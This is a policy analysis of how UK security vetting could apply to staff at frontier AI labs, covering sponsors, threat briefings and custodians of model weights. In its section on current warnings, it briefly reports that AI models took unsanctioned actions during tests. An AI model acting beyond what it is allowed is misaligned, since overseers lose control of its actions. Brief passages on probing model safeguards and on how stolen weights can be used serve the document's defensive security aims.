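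The written rules are more open than the complaint suggests. A company does not need an FSC to bid, and officials must not favour companies that have one when shortlisting. Sandher-Jones said that in most cases neither a company nor an individual needs clearance before bidding starts. Officials can discuss a project with an uncleared company. They can also show its staff SECRET material on government premises if those staff are cleared, and the contracting authority must sponsor their clearances. If the company needs classified papers in its own office to prepare a bid, ISAC can carry out checks for a provisional FSC. Otherwise, the company may be able to bid without one, on condition that it gets full clearance before the contract is awarded.

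Subcontractors have less freedom to sponsor their own staff. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026), a defence company must consult the MOD's project team before bringing in a lab without an FSC, and may not discuss anything SECRET in the early talks. The company arranges vetting for a minimum number of the lab's people, normally two, and needs the project team's approval before requesting more. The lab cannot receive SECRET material on a provisional FSC. If one of the first people fails vetting, the MOD may reconsider the lab's suitability.

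All these openings depend on an official or a defence company approaching the lab, or at least taking its interest seriously. That is an obstacle for a start-up that nobody in the MOD has heard of, but much less so for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose products officials already know. Their difficulty would probably come later, when the MOD has chosen their bid but cannot sign the contract until the site has its clearance. If ISAC refuses clearance, the MOD can give the work to another bidder.

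### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The change most likely to help AI companies is the Defence Tech Scaler, a pilot scheme in the *Defence Industrial Strategy*. It is initially for providers of software, data and AI, and is open to both small and established suppliers. The MOD promises new entrants a clear account of the requirements, access to its data and "clearance sponsorship". It is unclear from the strategy whether sponsorship would begin before a company had a contract. If it did, the companies accepted would no longer need a contract to get clearance and clearance to get a contract. If it began only afterwards, the scheme would help them with a step that the contracting authority already handles.

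Other parts of the strategy could help indirectly by creating more contracts. The MOD committed to spending at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies, including AI, from 2026. UK Defence Innovation, which it launched in July 2025, has a protected budget of £400 million and exemptions from the ministry's standard procurement rules. Those exemptions would let it buy from a lab more quickly, but the lab's engineers would presumably still need vetting for SECRET work.

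The strategy also promised a Defence Office for Small Business Growth, which the law firm Gowling WLG says has since launched. The office's listed tasks concern access to contracts, exports and finance, and a subsidiary with 300 staff and a rich American parent would probably not count as a small business anyway.

An undated page on the UK Government Security website sets out a plan to pilot ISAC's assurance in smaller departments and expand it across government within three years. The expansion could matter more to labs than any of the defence schemes, because a contract with a civil department might then count towards IPSA, though ISAC would have to change the 2021 criteria first.

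The rules have barely changed. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) reissued its subcontracting notice in April 2026, and the only change it describes is removing Sweden from a list of countries with special requirements. The MOD's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* page, last updated in June 2026, also lists a new notice on security aspects letters.

### Why a lab's silence proves nothing

Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic could already have site clearance (FSC) in London without the public knowing. The MOD treats a company's FSC status as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because publicity would draw attention to the site and raise the threat to it. The company may tell only government personnel and other cleared suppliers. It cannot mention the clearance or its employees' security status in publicity or recruitment adverts.

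Under a similar rule, companies may not use IPSA status for marketing or declare it in public-facing material, though ISAC can confirm the limited circumstances in which they may disclose it. The published totals of 277 companies and more than 700 sites do not include names.

A press release about a defence contract would not show whether a particular lab has a cleared site either, since the work might be at OFFICIAL or take place entirely on government premises. Officials can ask ISAC, which keeps the database.

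## Which government bodies could sponsor staff who work on no classified contract?

No government body has a duty to sponsor a lab employee who does no government work, but several could if ministers or officials accepted responsibility for the post. UKSV's *National security vetting* states that the departmental authority responsible for a post sets its vetting requirement. The MOD is that authority for an engineer on a defence project, but when an employee looks after commercial model weights, only the lab is responsible for the post.

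UK Security Vetting tells contractors that their sponsor will be the organisation that owns the requirement for clearance. A lab that claimed to own the requirement because it wants its staff vetted would still need someone in government, or at a cleared site, to approve its sponsor account.

A government body would therefore have to sponsor the clearances without buying anything from the lab. Officials already do something similar in several industries, where private employees need clearance because of where they work or what they could damage.

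### Industries whose staff already need vetting

| Group | Legal basis | Sponsor | Levels | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear staff | Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 | The company, if the nuclear regulator allows it | CTC, SC and DV | Probably the industry, through the regulator's charges |
| Airport staff | A ministerial direction under the Aviation Security Act 1982 | The employer, through the aviation regulator | Accreditation Check or CTC | The employer |
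| Water company staff | A requirement from the environment department | Presumably the company | CTC, with SC for some | Presumably the company |
| Telecoms staff | General security powers; no clear vetting rule | None for the company's own checks | Set by the company | Presumably the company or its supplier |
| Cyber incident responders | A contract with the National Cyber Security Centre | The centre | DV, for up to two people | Unclear |
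| Secondees to the centre | The secondment | Presumably the centre | SC | The employer pays the salary; the vetting cost is unclear |

The nuclear industry is the closest parallel. A company that runs a nuclear site needs a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The plan specifies which posts need vetting, and the company must ensure everyone in those posts has passed an ONR-approved assessment of their character and integrity. ONR's *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, reproduces the wording of the 2003 regulations that set these requirements.

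Another part of the regulations covers companies that hold sensitive nuclear information, and its vetting rule extends to uranium enrichment equipment and software they hold. The rule applies even if the government hasn't ordered the software. Enrichment software is similar to model weights in that both can sit on a private company's computers and a hostile state would like to copy them. Ministers would need new legal powers to write a similar rule for weights.

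Suppose Rolls-Royce SMR, which designs small nuclear reactors, hires an engineer to work on sensitive designs. The company completes her BPSS check and starts the clearance application itself. ONR is the vetting authority for the industry, so it is responsible for the decision and judges how much risk is acceptable. If it refuses her, it tells her and the company. If it clears her, the company monitors her and reports any concerns. A public body with legal powers has decided that people in her position need clearance, even though no government department employs her or buys her work.

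ONR lists about 40 approved sponsors, though many are separate sites belonging to one company. A company can qualify before it runs a site, once the government has let it enter licensing or the formal assessment of a reactor design. ONR also counts people on an approved sponsor's payroll as staff rather than contractors, which can affect how long a CTC or SC lasts. A lab in a scheme like this might avoid the shorter review cycle for contractors without a cleared site.

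The industry appears to cover the cost, since ONR recovers its spending on civil nuclear security from the companies it regulates, under fees regulations made in 2005.

The Transport Secretary issues a direction that defines which aviation roles need vetting and at what level. Companies in the industry can see the direction, but the government does not publish the full text, for national security reasons. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the industry's regulator, explains the process on its *National security vetting* page. An employer that needs someone cleared to CTC applies to the CAA, pays a charge and explains how the job fits the direction. The CAA may then let the employer use the online vetting system directly, but it keeps control of refusals and withdrawals.

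Employers also pay for the lower-level Accreditation Check. *Get clearance guidance*, a manual for employers who request these checks, says employers do not pay for the first one if the applicant already holds a valid national security clearance.

The aviation arrangement would suit an AI lab well, although a Counter-Terrorist Check would be the wrong level of clearance for someone who guards model weights. A minister would list the jobs that need clearance, a regulator would handle applications and the lab would pay. But the Transport Secretary's powers here cover only aviation, and AI companies have no equivalent of the Civil Aviation Authority.

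### Water and telecoms

A department can require clearance for only a few people in a large private workforce, as in the water industry. Water UK's *Employment Screening Guidance for the Water Industry* (2018) records a requirement from Defra, the environment department, that anyone who knows about two or more critical sites must hold CTC, presumably because that person could help to attack several sites at once.

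The rest of the guidance is advice from Water UK, the industry's trade body, which suggests SC for senior security staff because they know where a company is weakest. It recommends vetting, on top of an extended BPSS check, for privileged staff who run the control systems or data centres, and BPSS alone for frontline IT staff. A lab could divide its workforce similarly, with vetting for the few who can copy weights and ordinary screening for everyone else.

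The legal basis is less clear in the water industry than in the nuclear industry. Ministers can issue security directions to water companies under section 208 of the Water Industry Act 1991. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's page *Security and Emergencies* identifies a 2022 direction, amended in 2024, as the main one. It is uncertain whether Defra's CTC rule rests on that direction. Water UK does not say who sponsors or pays for the clearances, but it advises that whoever administers them should hold one.

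Telecoms is a weaker precedent. According to *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022*, the government's response to a consultation, ministers can set specific security measures for telecoms providers by regulation, and the regulator Ofcom monitors and enforces them. Ministers could perhaps use this power to require checks on certain staff, but a general duty to keep a network secure does not make a department responsible for any individual post.

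Telecoms companies can also set their own checks. BT's *Third Party Pre Employment Checks Policy* (2025) sets out its own vetting levels for suppliers' staff and provides contract clauses. A lab could do the same now for its cleaners, cloud engineers and security guards, without a sponsor.

### Two schemes at the National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, vets private employees without any special law. It runs a scheme for companies that help organisations recover from cyber attacks. The scheme's application form (NCSC, 2022) required at least one senior person at each company to hold DV. The NCSC offered to sponsor up to two people per company, so that it would have cover if one left, and would admit a company while the first DV application was still in progress. These terms may have changed since.

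Each company signs a contract with the NCSC but sells its services to its own customers, which differs from the defence contracts that normally lead to clearance. The NCSC admits a company to the scheme only if it passes a commercial questionnaire, a technical assessment and an interview. The company then reports on its clearances every year. The NCSC created the need for vetting by making DV a condition of membership.

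This is the most useful precedent for a lab because it requires no legislation. The NCSC, or another body with similar standing, could set up a scheme for companies that hold very capable models. Members might have to meet security standards, report incidents and have a few named people cleared. Officials would still have to explain why those people needed clearance. Receiving classified warnings about hackers would be easier to defend as a reason than looking after the lab's own files.

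The other scheme, Industry 100, brings private-sector specialists into the NCSC part-time and requires all of them to hold SC. They work there between one day a month and one day a week, and their employers keep paying their salaries so that they stay independent. The scheme had 160 participants by October 2025, 43 of them new that year, and has expanded in subjects including AI.

A lab could offer its security engineers for these placements, and those the NCSC chose would get SC. But if one of them was a weight custodian, officials would have vetted her for the work she does at the NCSC one day a month, not for her job as a custodian. The clearance would also lose its purpose when the placement ended. Sending custodians on secondment just to have them vetted would be a poor use of the scheme, and the NCSC picks people for their skills anyway.

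Foreign governments and international organisations can also sponsor UK nationals. UK Security Vetting lets them apply through the Cabinet Office for someone who needs access to international material classified CONFIDENTIAL or higher. An American agency might do this for a British employee of an American lab, but only if she needed to see the agency's classified information, and looking after the lab's model weights would not meet that condition.

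### What the labs' agreements with the government cover

The government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do together and normally have no legal force. The best-known work under these relationships is model testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI receives models before their release and assesses their capabilities and risks. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the testing agreements as voluntary.

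The companies also share information with AISI that they keep from the public. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published by AISI, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI provided tools and details of their safeguards so that AISI researchers could look for weaknesses. AISI has also expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum.

In this work, "security" mostly means whether someone can misuse a model or get past its safeguards. It is unclear from public accounts whether any of the agreements covers the trustworthiness of lab staff. Such a term would be surprising, because the sensitive information mostly goes from the labs to the government and already belongs to the companies. A lab might reasonably ask whether AISI's researchers are trustworthy enough to see its safeguards, and AISI can arrange vetting for its own staff through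 DSIT.

Lab staff would need vetting if the government shared sensitive information with them. If AISI discovered a dangerous ability in a model and classified its findings at SECRET, for example, the lab's engineers would need SC to read them and fix the problem. DSIT could then sponsor those engineers. A future agreement could go further by naming the posts that control model weights and making DSIT responsible for their vetting requirement. In return, the lab would have to accept duties such as reporting concerns about the people in those posts. The voluntary testing agreements do not seem to create either need on their own.

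### Five possible sponsors

| Body | Tie to the labs | Power to require vetting | Ability to provide aftercare | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, including AISI | Voluntary testing and research | None over labs | Would rely heavily on the labs | Tests the companies whose staff it would vouch for |
| MOD | Defence contracts, where they exist | Through contracts | Strongest | Is a potential customer |
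| NCSC | Cyber security advice and secondments | Through contracts and scheme membership | Good for small numbers | Is part of an intelligence agency |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) | Security advice | None | Expert, but used to advising | Is part of MI5, which supplies vetting records |
| Home Office | Visas and national security policy | None over labs | Little contact with lab managers | Decides foreign researchers' visas |

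DSIT is the most natural department to take responsibility, because it already runs AI policy and AISI's researchers know the labs well. But it cannot compel labs to take part, so a lab that disliked the vetting rules could decline.

DSIT's relationship with the labs is also less secure than it looks. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not be able to test new models from either company. The Indian Express wrote that the White House had reportedly asked the companies to withhold models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI published a letter saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

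AISI's testing creates the clearest conflict of interest. Its researchers need the labs' goodwill to see unreleased models. If AISI were also the sponsor, its officials might hesitate to report a concern about a senior engineer who arranges that access. A lab whose staff were waiting for clearance might also feel less able to dispute a critical AISI report, even if nobody at AISI linked the two.

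Departments cannot currently overrule UKSV's advice against a clearance, which provides some protection. DSIT could also give sponsorship to security staff outside AISI, who would have no part in testing and would not tell the testers about individual cases. One body can regulate companies and vet their staff, as ONR does, but ONR has legal powers and does not depend on the companies' goodwill to inspect them. DSIT has neither advantage, so it would need a stronger separation between sponsorship and testing.

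The MOD has the most experience of supervising clearances in private companies, and the *IPSA Policy* (2021) requires approved companies to give their cleared staff the same degree of aftercare as the government gives its own. But the MOD's authority comes from its contracts, and without one it would have to explain why the security of a commercial chatbot was a defence responsibility. Some researchers at the labs would probably object to military sponsorship. The MOD would also have a commercial interest in staying on good terms with companies whose products it might buy.

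The NCSC could probably start soonest. It has already sponsored small numbers of private employees, it understands how hackers steal files, and a membership scheme would give it some control over the companies. Aftercare for two people per company is a modest task, but if each lab wanted dozens of people vetted, the NCSC would need more staff or would have to make the labs do most of the work, as the nuclear regulator does.

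The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which may want to use the labs' most capable models. A lab's foreign customers and employees might suspect that sponsorship gave GCHQ influence inside the company. The same suspicion would apply to the NPSA, which is part of MI5. As a sponsor, the NPSA would also be asking MI5 to search its records on the applicant, so it would hardly be independent of the agency doing the check.

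The NPSA would be more useful as an adviser than as a sponsor. The government based IPSA on a model of good personnel security that the NPSA's predecessor developed. NPSA staff could use a similar model to assess whether a lab's managers can supervise cleared employees, and leave decisions about individuals to another body.

The Home Office is the hardest sponsor to justify. It leads on many threats from hostile states, but it has no particular responsibility for how a software company guards its property. It also decides whether foreign researchers can stay in the UK, so an engineer on a work visa might be reluctant to tell it about a new partner or a debt. Aftercare depends on people reporting such things.

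If ministers wanted to act without new legislation, the most workable arrangement would probably be for DSIT to define the posts and accept responsibility for them, and for a team separate from AISI to sponsor the applications. The NPSA could assess the labs' aftercare. An NCSC scheme would be simpler for a few people who need to work with cyber officials.

### The case for public sponsorship

The main argument is that a theft would harm people outside the company. If a hostile state copied the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the lab would lose some of its commercial lead, but hospitals and banks might suffer the resulting attacks. A lab that considered only its own losses would spend too little on preventing theft. Water companies are in a similar position because contaminated water harms customers more than shareholders, which is partly why the state takes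 an interest in who runs their control systems.

A sceptic could reply that a stolen model loses its value quickly, because open models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On these figures, a thief would gain less than a year's advantage over someone who waited for the next open model.

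But the figures cover only cyber tasks and count from the date a closed model was released, so a thief who took an unreleased model would be further ahead. A few months also matter a great deal if defenders are using the time to repair their systems, as the government is. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were trying to fix them faster. The sceptic is probably right that no single set of weights justifies years of vetting, but the post shouldn't be judged by a single set, because a custodian who keeps her job will also have access to later models.

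### Objections and replies

One objection is that public officials would be working to benefit rich private companies. UKSV has limited capacity, and an application from a lab could delay one from a police force. The best reply is that few people would need vetting. In the earlier invented example, Alder UK had eight weight custodians among 300 staff. If that ratio held for the roughly 1,200 places that Anthropic and OpenAI have planned in London, 32 people would need vetting. The NCSC's secondment scheme alone had five times as many participants. Labs could also pay the full cost, as employers do in aviation.

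Paying for vetting would not be enough if the queue was the problem. In 2022, when airlines and airports were short of staff, the government introduced priority measures for aviation vetting. Passenger Terminal Today reported that the average time for an aviation CTC fell from 20 days in March to under 10. Ministers were willing to prioritise one private industry when the public wanted to fly, but they might not do the same for three AI companies, and SC and DV take more work than CTC.

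Favouritism is a more serious problem. If DSIT sponsored staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic but refused a smaller British company, the three would have an advantage in bidding for sensitive work. Customers might also treat sponsorship as a government endorsement of the product. Written criteria would help a good deal. The NCSC admits any incident-response company that meets its standard, and the aviation rules apply to defined jobs whoever the employer is. DSIT could base eligibility on how capable a company's model is and how much damage its theft would cause. It could also ban companies from mentioning the scheme in advertising, as the MOD does with IPSA.

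Even fair criteria would favour large companies, because only they can afford to train the most capable models. That seems acceptable if the purpose is to protect those models, but it would be harder to defend if clearance gave the companies a head start on unrelated government contracts.

The last objection is that a department relying on a lab's models could find it awkward to withdraw a clearance from one of the lab's leading engineers. The lab would also depend on the department, because an official's decision could remove someone from a job at a private company. An independent appeal would reduce this second risk. The first risk is harder to reduce, though a sponsor with no role in buying or testing models would be under less pressure to keep a clearance in place.

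Dependence on the United States is a separate problem. Asked how long the restored access to models would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit reports that, earlier in 2026, the Trump administration blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. If the US government applied a similar restriction to the companies' own employees, British custodians in London could lose all access to the weights, and the posts that DSIT had built its vetting scheme for would be left empty. The risk is probably smaller at Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London, but its parent company is also American.

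## Which staff would need clearance to receive classified threat information?

To receive classified warnings, a frontier lab would need clearance for only a handful of people: its head of security, one or two threat analysts, someone who investigates insiders, and a manager senior enough to act on the warnings. These staff would be easier to sponsor than those who guard model weights, because the secrets they would see belong to the government.

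### What a warning might contain

The most useful warnings would probably concern a named group's plans, its methods of breaking in, or a suspected insider. For example, an agency might learn that a foreign intelligence service has told its hackers to steal a particular unreleased model, that they get in through a flaw in remote-access software that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, or that the service has paid one of the lab's engineers.

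Insider threats are already a practical concern for the labs. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, the US Justice Department announced on 13 October 2026 that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to identify OpenAI officials likely to meet Saudi ministers. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI found the device, but an agency that knows about an employee's contacts with a foreign state could warn a company before anyone plants a device.

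Labs face the same threat when they recruit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Anthropic adds in the filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

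A lab would want threat warnings before they became public, because attackers read public warnings and change their methods. An agency may also delay publishing a warning for weeks while it watches a group. Early notice matters more to a lab than to most companies because a lab cannot get stolen weights back. UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and AI safety*, citing the Guardian, reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has said the labs' protections could not prevent a hostile state from stealing an undisclosed model. If he is right, a warning would help only if the lab could take drastic action, such as taking the model offline.

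### The clearance each kind of warning needs

Agencies classify threat information partly to protect how they obtained it. A list of internet addresses to block might be unclassified if it came from a hacked company's records, but SECRET if it came from a spy. A lab therefore couldn't tell from a warning's subject alone which clearance its staff would need.

The table applies the rules in *National security vetting* to some invented warnings.

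| Classification and frequency | Example | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Internet addresses to block | BPSS or an equivalent check |
| SECRET, in an exceptional case | An urgent warning about one attack | Possibly only BPSS, with supervision and written authorisation |
| SECRET, regularly | Monthly briefings on groups that target AI companies | SC |
| SECRET codeword | A report from a source known to few officials | Enhanced SC |
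| TOP SECRET, occasionally and under supervision | A hostile service's long-term plans | SC |
| TOP SECRET codeword, even once | Intercepted messages between the attackers | DV |

In an emergency, officials could perhaps brief an employee at SECRET level who had passed a BPSS check but did not have SC. They could not do the same with TOP SECRET codeword material, because any access to it requires DV. A lab that wanted to receive warnings based on that material would need to have staff cleared before a warning arose.

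Security Check (SC) clearance might give a lab less threat information than it wants, because agencies often restrict intercepted communications to a short list of people. Intercepts may be the best evidence of what a foreign hacking group intends to do. An analyst with SC would still receive a good deal of information, but perhaps without the most precise details.

Creating an enhanced SC role for one or two people at a lab seems hardly worthwhile, since DV would presumably cover the same material.

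### The people a lab would put forward

The head of security is the obvious candidate, since that person would have to decide how to respond to a threat and is likely to know how to handle secrets. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's global head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

She may not know which of the lab's thousands of machines run the vulnerable software, so she would need a threat analyst who does. The analyst would compare the warning with the lab's own records and might find that the attackers had already been inside for a month. If only one analyst held a clearance, nobody could cover for them during holidays. This is why the NCSC offered to sponsor two people at each company in its incident-response scheme.

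A warning about an employee would go to an insider-risk investigator, who looks for signs that staff are misusing their access. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles of this kind. An investigator would often need only the person's name and the period to examine, so SC clearance would probably be enough unless the agency wanted to explain where its suspicion came from.

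The last person who needs clearance is a senior manager who can stop a training run, withdraw a product or suspend a colleague. These decisions can be very expensive, and an executive who is asked to make one without being told why might reasonably refuse. The agency also needs a contact outside the security team in case it suspects someone on that team.

A sensible starting point would be Developed Vetting (DV) for the head of security and one analyst, and Security Check (SC) clearance for the others. A London office would then need about five clearances, even if it employed hundreds of people. The senior manager is the hardest to choose, because at OpenAI and Anthropic the person with the power to shut down a system may work in California. A cleared manager in London could then have to ask an uncleared boss to act on information she can't share.

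### Briefings in a government building

A lab without site clearance could still send its staff to read SECRET papers on government premises. The Ministry of Defence already allows this during early talks about a contract, if the contracting authority sponsors the visitors' clearances.

An official who shares secret information orally must make its classification clear and tell the listeners that the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act apply. The official must also make clear that the talks do not commit the authority to anything and that the authority can end them without explanation.

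A threat briefing could follow the same procedure almost unchanged. But the provision is for talks that come before a classified contract, and it assumes that officials will need to disclose only a limited amount. Lab staff being briefed on a hacking group would not be discussing a contract, so there would be no contracting authority to sponsor them. Officials could not honestly get round this by inviting the lab to discuss a project they did not intend to buy.

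Another department could still copy the arrangement, because each department sets the vetting requirements for the posts it is responsible for. It would have to decide that its job included warning AI labs, name the posts that would receive the warnings, and sponsor the people in them. The NCSC could probably do this for a few people through a membership scheme.

DSIT is the other candidate, although ministers may have moved its AI work. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's October speech.

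The vetting rules do not make clear whether staff who attend four supervised briefings a year would need SC. SC is for people with "long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access" to SECRET material, and these briefings are neither frequent nor uncontrolled. An official who read the rule strictly might conclude that BPSS was enough, but a regular programme is hardly the exceptional case that BPSS covers. Most officials would presumably choose SC to be safe.

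Meeting in a government building also has practical drawbacks. If hackers are inside the network overnight, a briefing in Whitehall the next day may come too late. Attendees must leave the papers behind, and they should not discuss the details back at their own office, which may not be secure, as the alleged recording device at OpenAI suggests.

### An illustration: two cleared people in a team of ten

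Alder UK, the invented company used earlier, has a security team of ten. The deputy head and one analyst hold SC, but the head of security, an American, does not. On Monday an NCSC official tells the two cleared staff, at SECRET, that a named group plans to steal Alder's newest model this week. The group has taken over accounts at the company that provides Alder's remote IT support. The official does not say how the NCSC knows.

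The two may not repeat any of this to their eight colleagues, including the head of security. They can still use their ordinary powers, so the analyst can search the login records herself and the deputy can have the support company's passwords reset without giving a reason. They should first ask the official which steps are safe, because a group that suddenly lost access to one lab might guess that the lab had been warned.

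Secrecy slows cleared staff down because they can't share the work with uncleared colleagues. If searching the records takes 40 hours of work, two cleared people need two and a half days, while the full team could finish in four hours. A colleague who doesn't know about the threat might also restore the support company's access when staff complain about their laptops.

Alder's best hope is a declassified summary, which leaves out the secret parts of the warning so that uncleared people can read it. The two employees cannot write it themselves because the agency that owns the information has to decide what is safe to release.

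| Detail | What the two cleared staff know | What the summary tells the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Who is attacking | The group's name | Nothing |
| Target | Alder's newest model | "Your most sensitive systems" |
| Way in | The support company's accounts | The same |
| Timing | This week | "Check today" |
| How the NCSC knows | Nothing | Nothing |

The summary solves most of the problem, because all ten people can search the records and the head of security can order the accounts closed. If the NCSC had finished it on Monday morning, Alder would hardly have needed cleared staff. They would be useful in the hours or days before a summary is ready, and for asking the official questions about it. The wait could be long if the information came from an ally and the NCSC needed its permission to share it.

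Some warnings cannot be reduced to a useful summary. Suppose the official needs to warn Alder that someone in its security team is working for a foreign state. Leaving the name out of the summary would put all ten under suspicion, but the suspect might read a summary that included it. The agency would have to speak to a cleared manager outside the team. She could remove the suspect's access, but if he challenged the decision, she might be unable to tell him or a tribunal the real reason.

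A summary can also be too vague to justify an expensive decision. "Hostile states are interested in AI companies" is true, but no executive would halt a training run because of it. The closer the wording comes to the evidence, the more likely the agency is to refuse to release it.

### How UK agencies warn AI companies now

Most known warnings from British agencies to companies are public or unclassified. The NCSC publishes advisories that name hostile groups and describe their methods. In April 2026 it warned that the Russian group APT28 was using vulnerable routers to steal passwords. In July it and its partners attributed a "zero-click" phishing campaign to LAUNDRY BEAR, a Russian state-supported group. A lab's whole security team can use these advisories as soon as they appear.

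MI5 also names suspects to people without clearance when the danger is widespread. In November 2025 it warned Parliament about two LinkedIn accounts allegedly acting for China's Ministry of State Security, according to City AM's *China threat policy questioned amid urgent MI5 warnings*. Parliamentary researchers could ignore messages from the accounts without knowing how MI5 had identified them. A similar alert would work well for a lab if foreign agents were posing as recruiters.

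Other advice is more general. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the minister Liz Kendall, in an open letter in April 2026, directed businesses to the NCSC's guidance and its Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks. After AI models carried out unsanctioned actions during tests that summer, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, publicly urged strong safeguards and real-time oversight. His statement was about the models' behaviour, not about spies who might steal them.

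MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre could produce the kind of analysis that labs want. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced the centre on 13 October 2026, and it works with the National Crime Agency and the NCSC, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, citing Politico Europe, adds that the centre will also draw on AISI's expertise and try to separate real threats from exaggeration.

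The centre's announced role is to inform the government, which will decide how to respond. Public accounts of the centre do not mention briefings for AI companies. The agencies may well brief labs privately, and neither side would have much reason to publicise it. But the public record gives labs no assurance that they would receive threat information classified SECRET.

### What the labs have asked for

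Anthropic made the clearest public request, to the US government. In its submission of 6 March 2025 to the White House science office on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) asked officials to speed up security clearances for industry professionals "to aid collaboration". It wanted clearances as a means of exchanging information, and did not ask the government to vet everyone who could copy its models.

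The same list of recommendations included classified and unclassified channels between American labs and the intelligence agencies. The company modeled these on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Labs and agencies would both share information, because a lab can see foreign groups misusing its models and an agency can see what those groups do elsewhere.

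Anthropic also wanted the labs to work systematically with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its plan would therefore have involved British agencies, but the faster clearances it requested were American.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the finished plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. This does not show whether any lab employee got a clearance sooner.

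The labs do not appear to have made an equivalent public request to the British government. techUK's complaint about clearances concerned companies that want defence contracts, which is a different problem. The labs may have raised the matter privately, or they may expect warnings to reach their London staff through their American parent companies. But an executive in San Francisco with an American clearance could not pass a classified warning to uncleared colleagues in London.

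A British request could be small. A lab could ask the NCSC to sponsor two people for DV, brief them in a government building, and send the rest of the security team an OFFICIAL summary as soon as possible. In return, the lab could regularly report how hostile groups were using its models, which would give the NCSC its own reason to continue the arrangement.

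## Would people who control model weights or run the computing clusters qualify?

A few of them would probably qualify, if a department accepted responsibility for their posts. Clearance usually depends on access to SECRET or TOP SECRET material. The weights on a lab's own servers are unclassified company property, so being able to copy them does not qualify an engineer for SC on that ground. But SC and DV are also open to people who could do as much damage as someone with access to secrets.

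### The "same degree of damage" ground

Under *National security vetting*, SC is available to people who have no SECRET access but are "in a position to directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". DV has the same ground, with TOP SECRET in place of SECRET. UKSV does not define "the same degree", so an official would presumably use the classification policy to judge whether the theft of a model could do as much harm as the loss of a SECRET document.

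The word "indirectly" matters most for a weight custodian, because copying the weights harms nobody until the thief runs the model and uses it against someone. The ground also depends on what a person could do, whatever their intentions, so even an honest custodian fits it.

The wording of the DV ground doesn't require the government to own whatever causes the damage. *Government security vetting*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank, describes the ground as covering roles that allow the same damage as direct access to TOP SECRET material. On that reading, only the size of the harm matters.

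### What a thief could do with a 2026 model

Stolen weights are easy to use. According to a study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief needs only the weights, computing power and the model's architecture (the design of its layers), which the thief might work out from the weights. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a US cent for about 750 words. The models of 2026 may cost more to run, but a hostile state could afford it.

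The evidence of possible harm is strongest for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cyber security, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An earlier OpenAI post defined the "Critical" threshold in terms of "hardened real-world critical systems", which would plausibly include those of banks and power companies. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, but it has a reason not to do so lightly, because the rating obliges it to add safeguards.

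A custodian of an ordinary commercial model may matter as much as a custodian of a restricted one. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's risk assessment, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, and released Fable 5 with software, separate from the weights, that blocks dangerous requests. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5 as well.

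An insider could also take a model newer than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic has built two successors and that its staff heavily use the more capable one. Anthropic calls it a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks.

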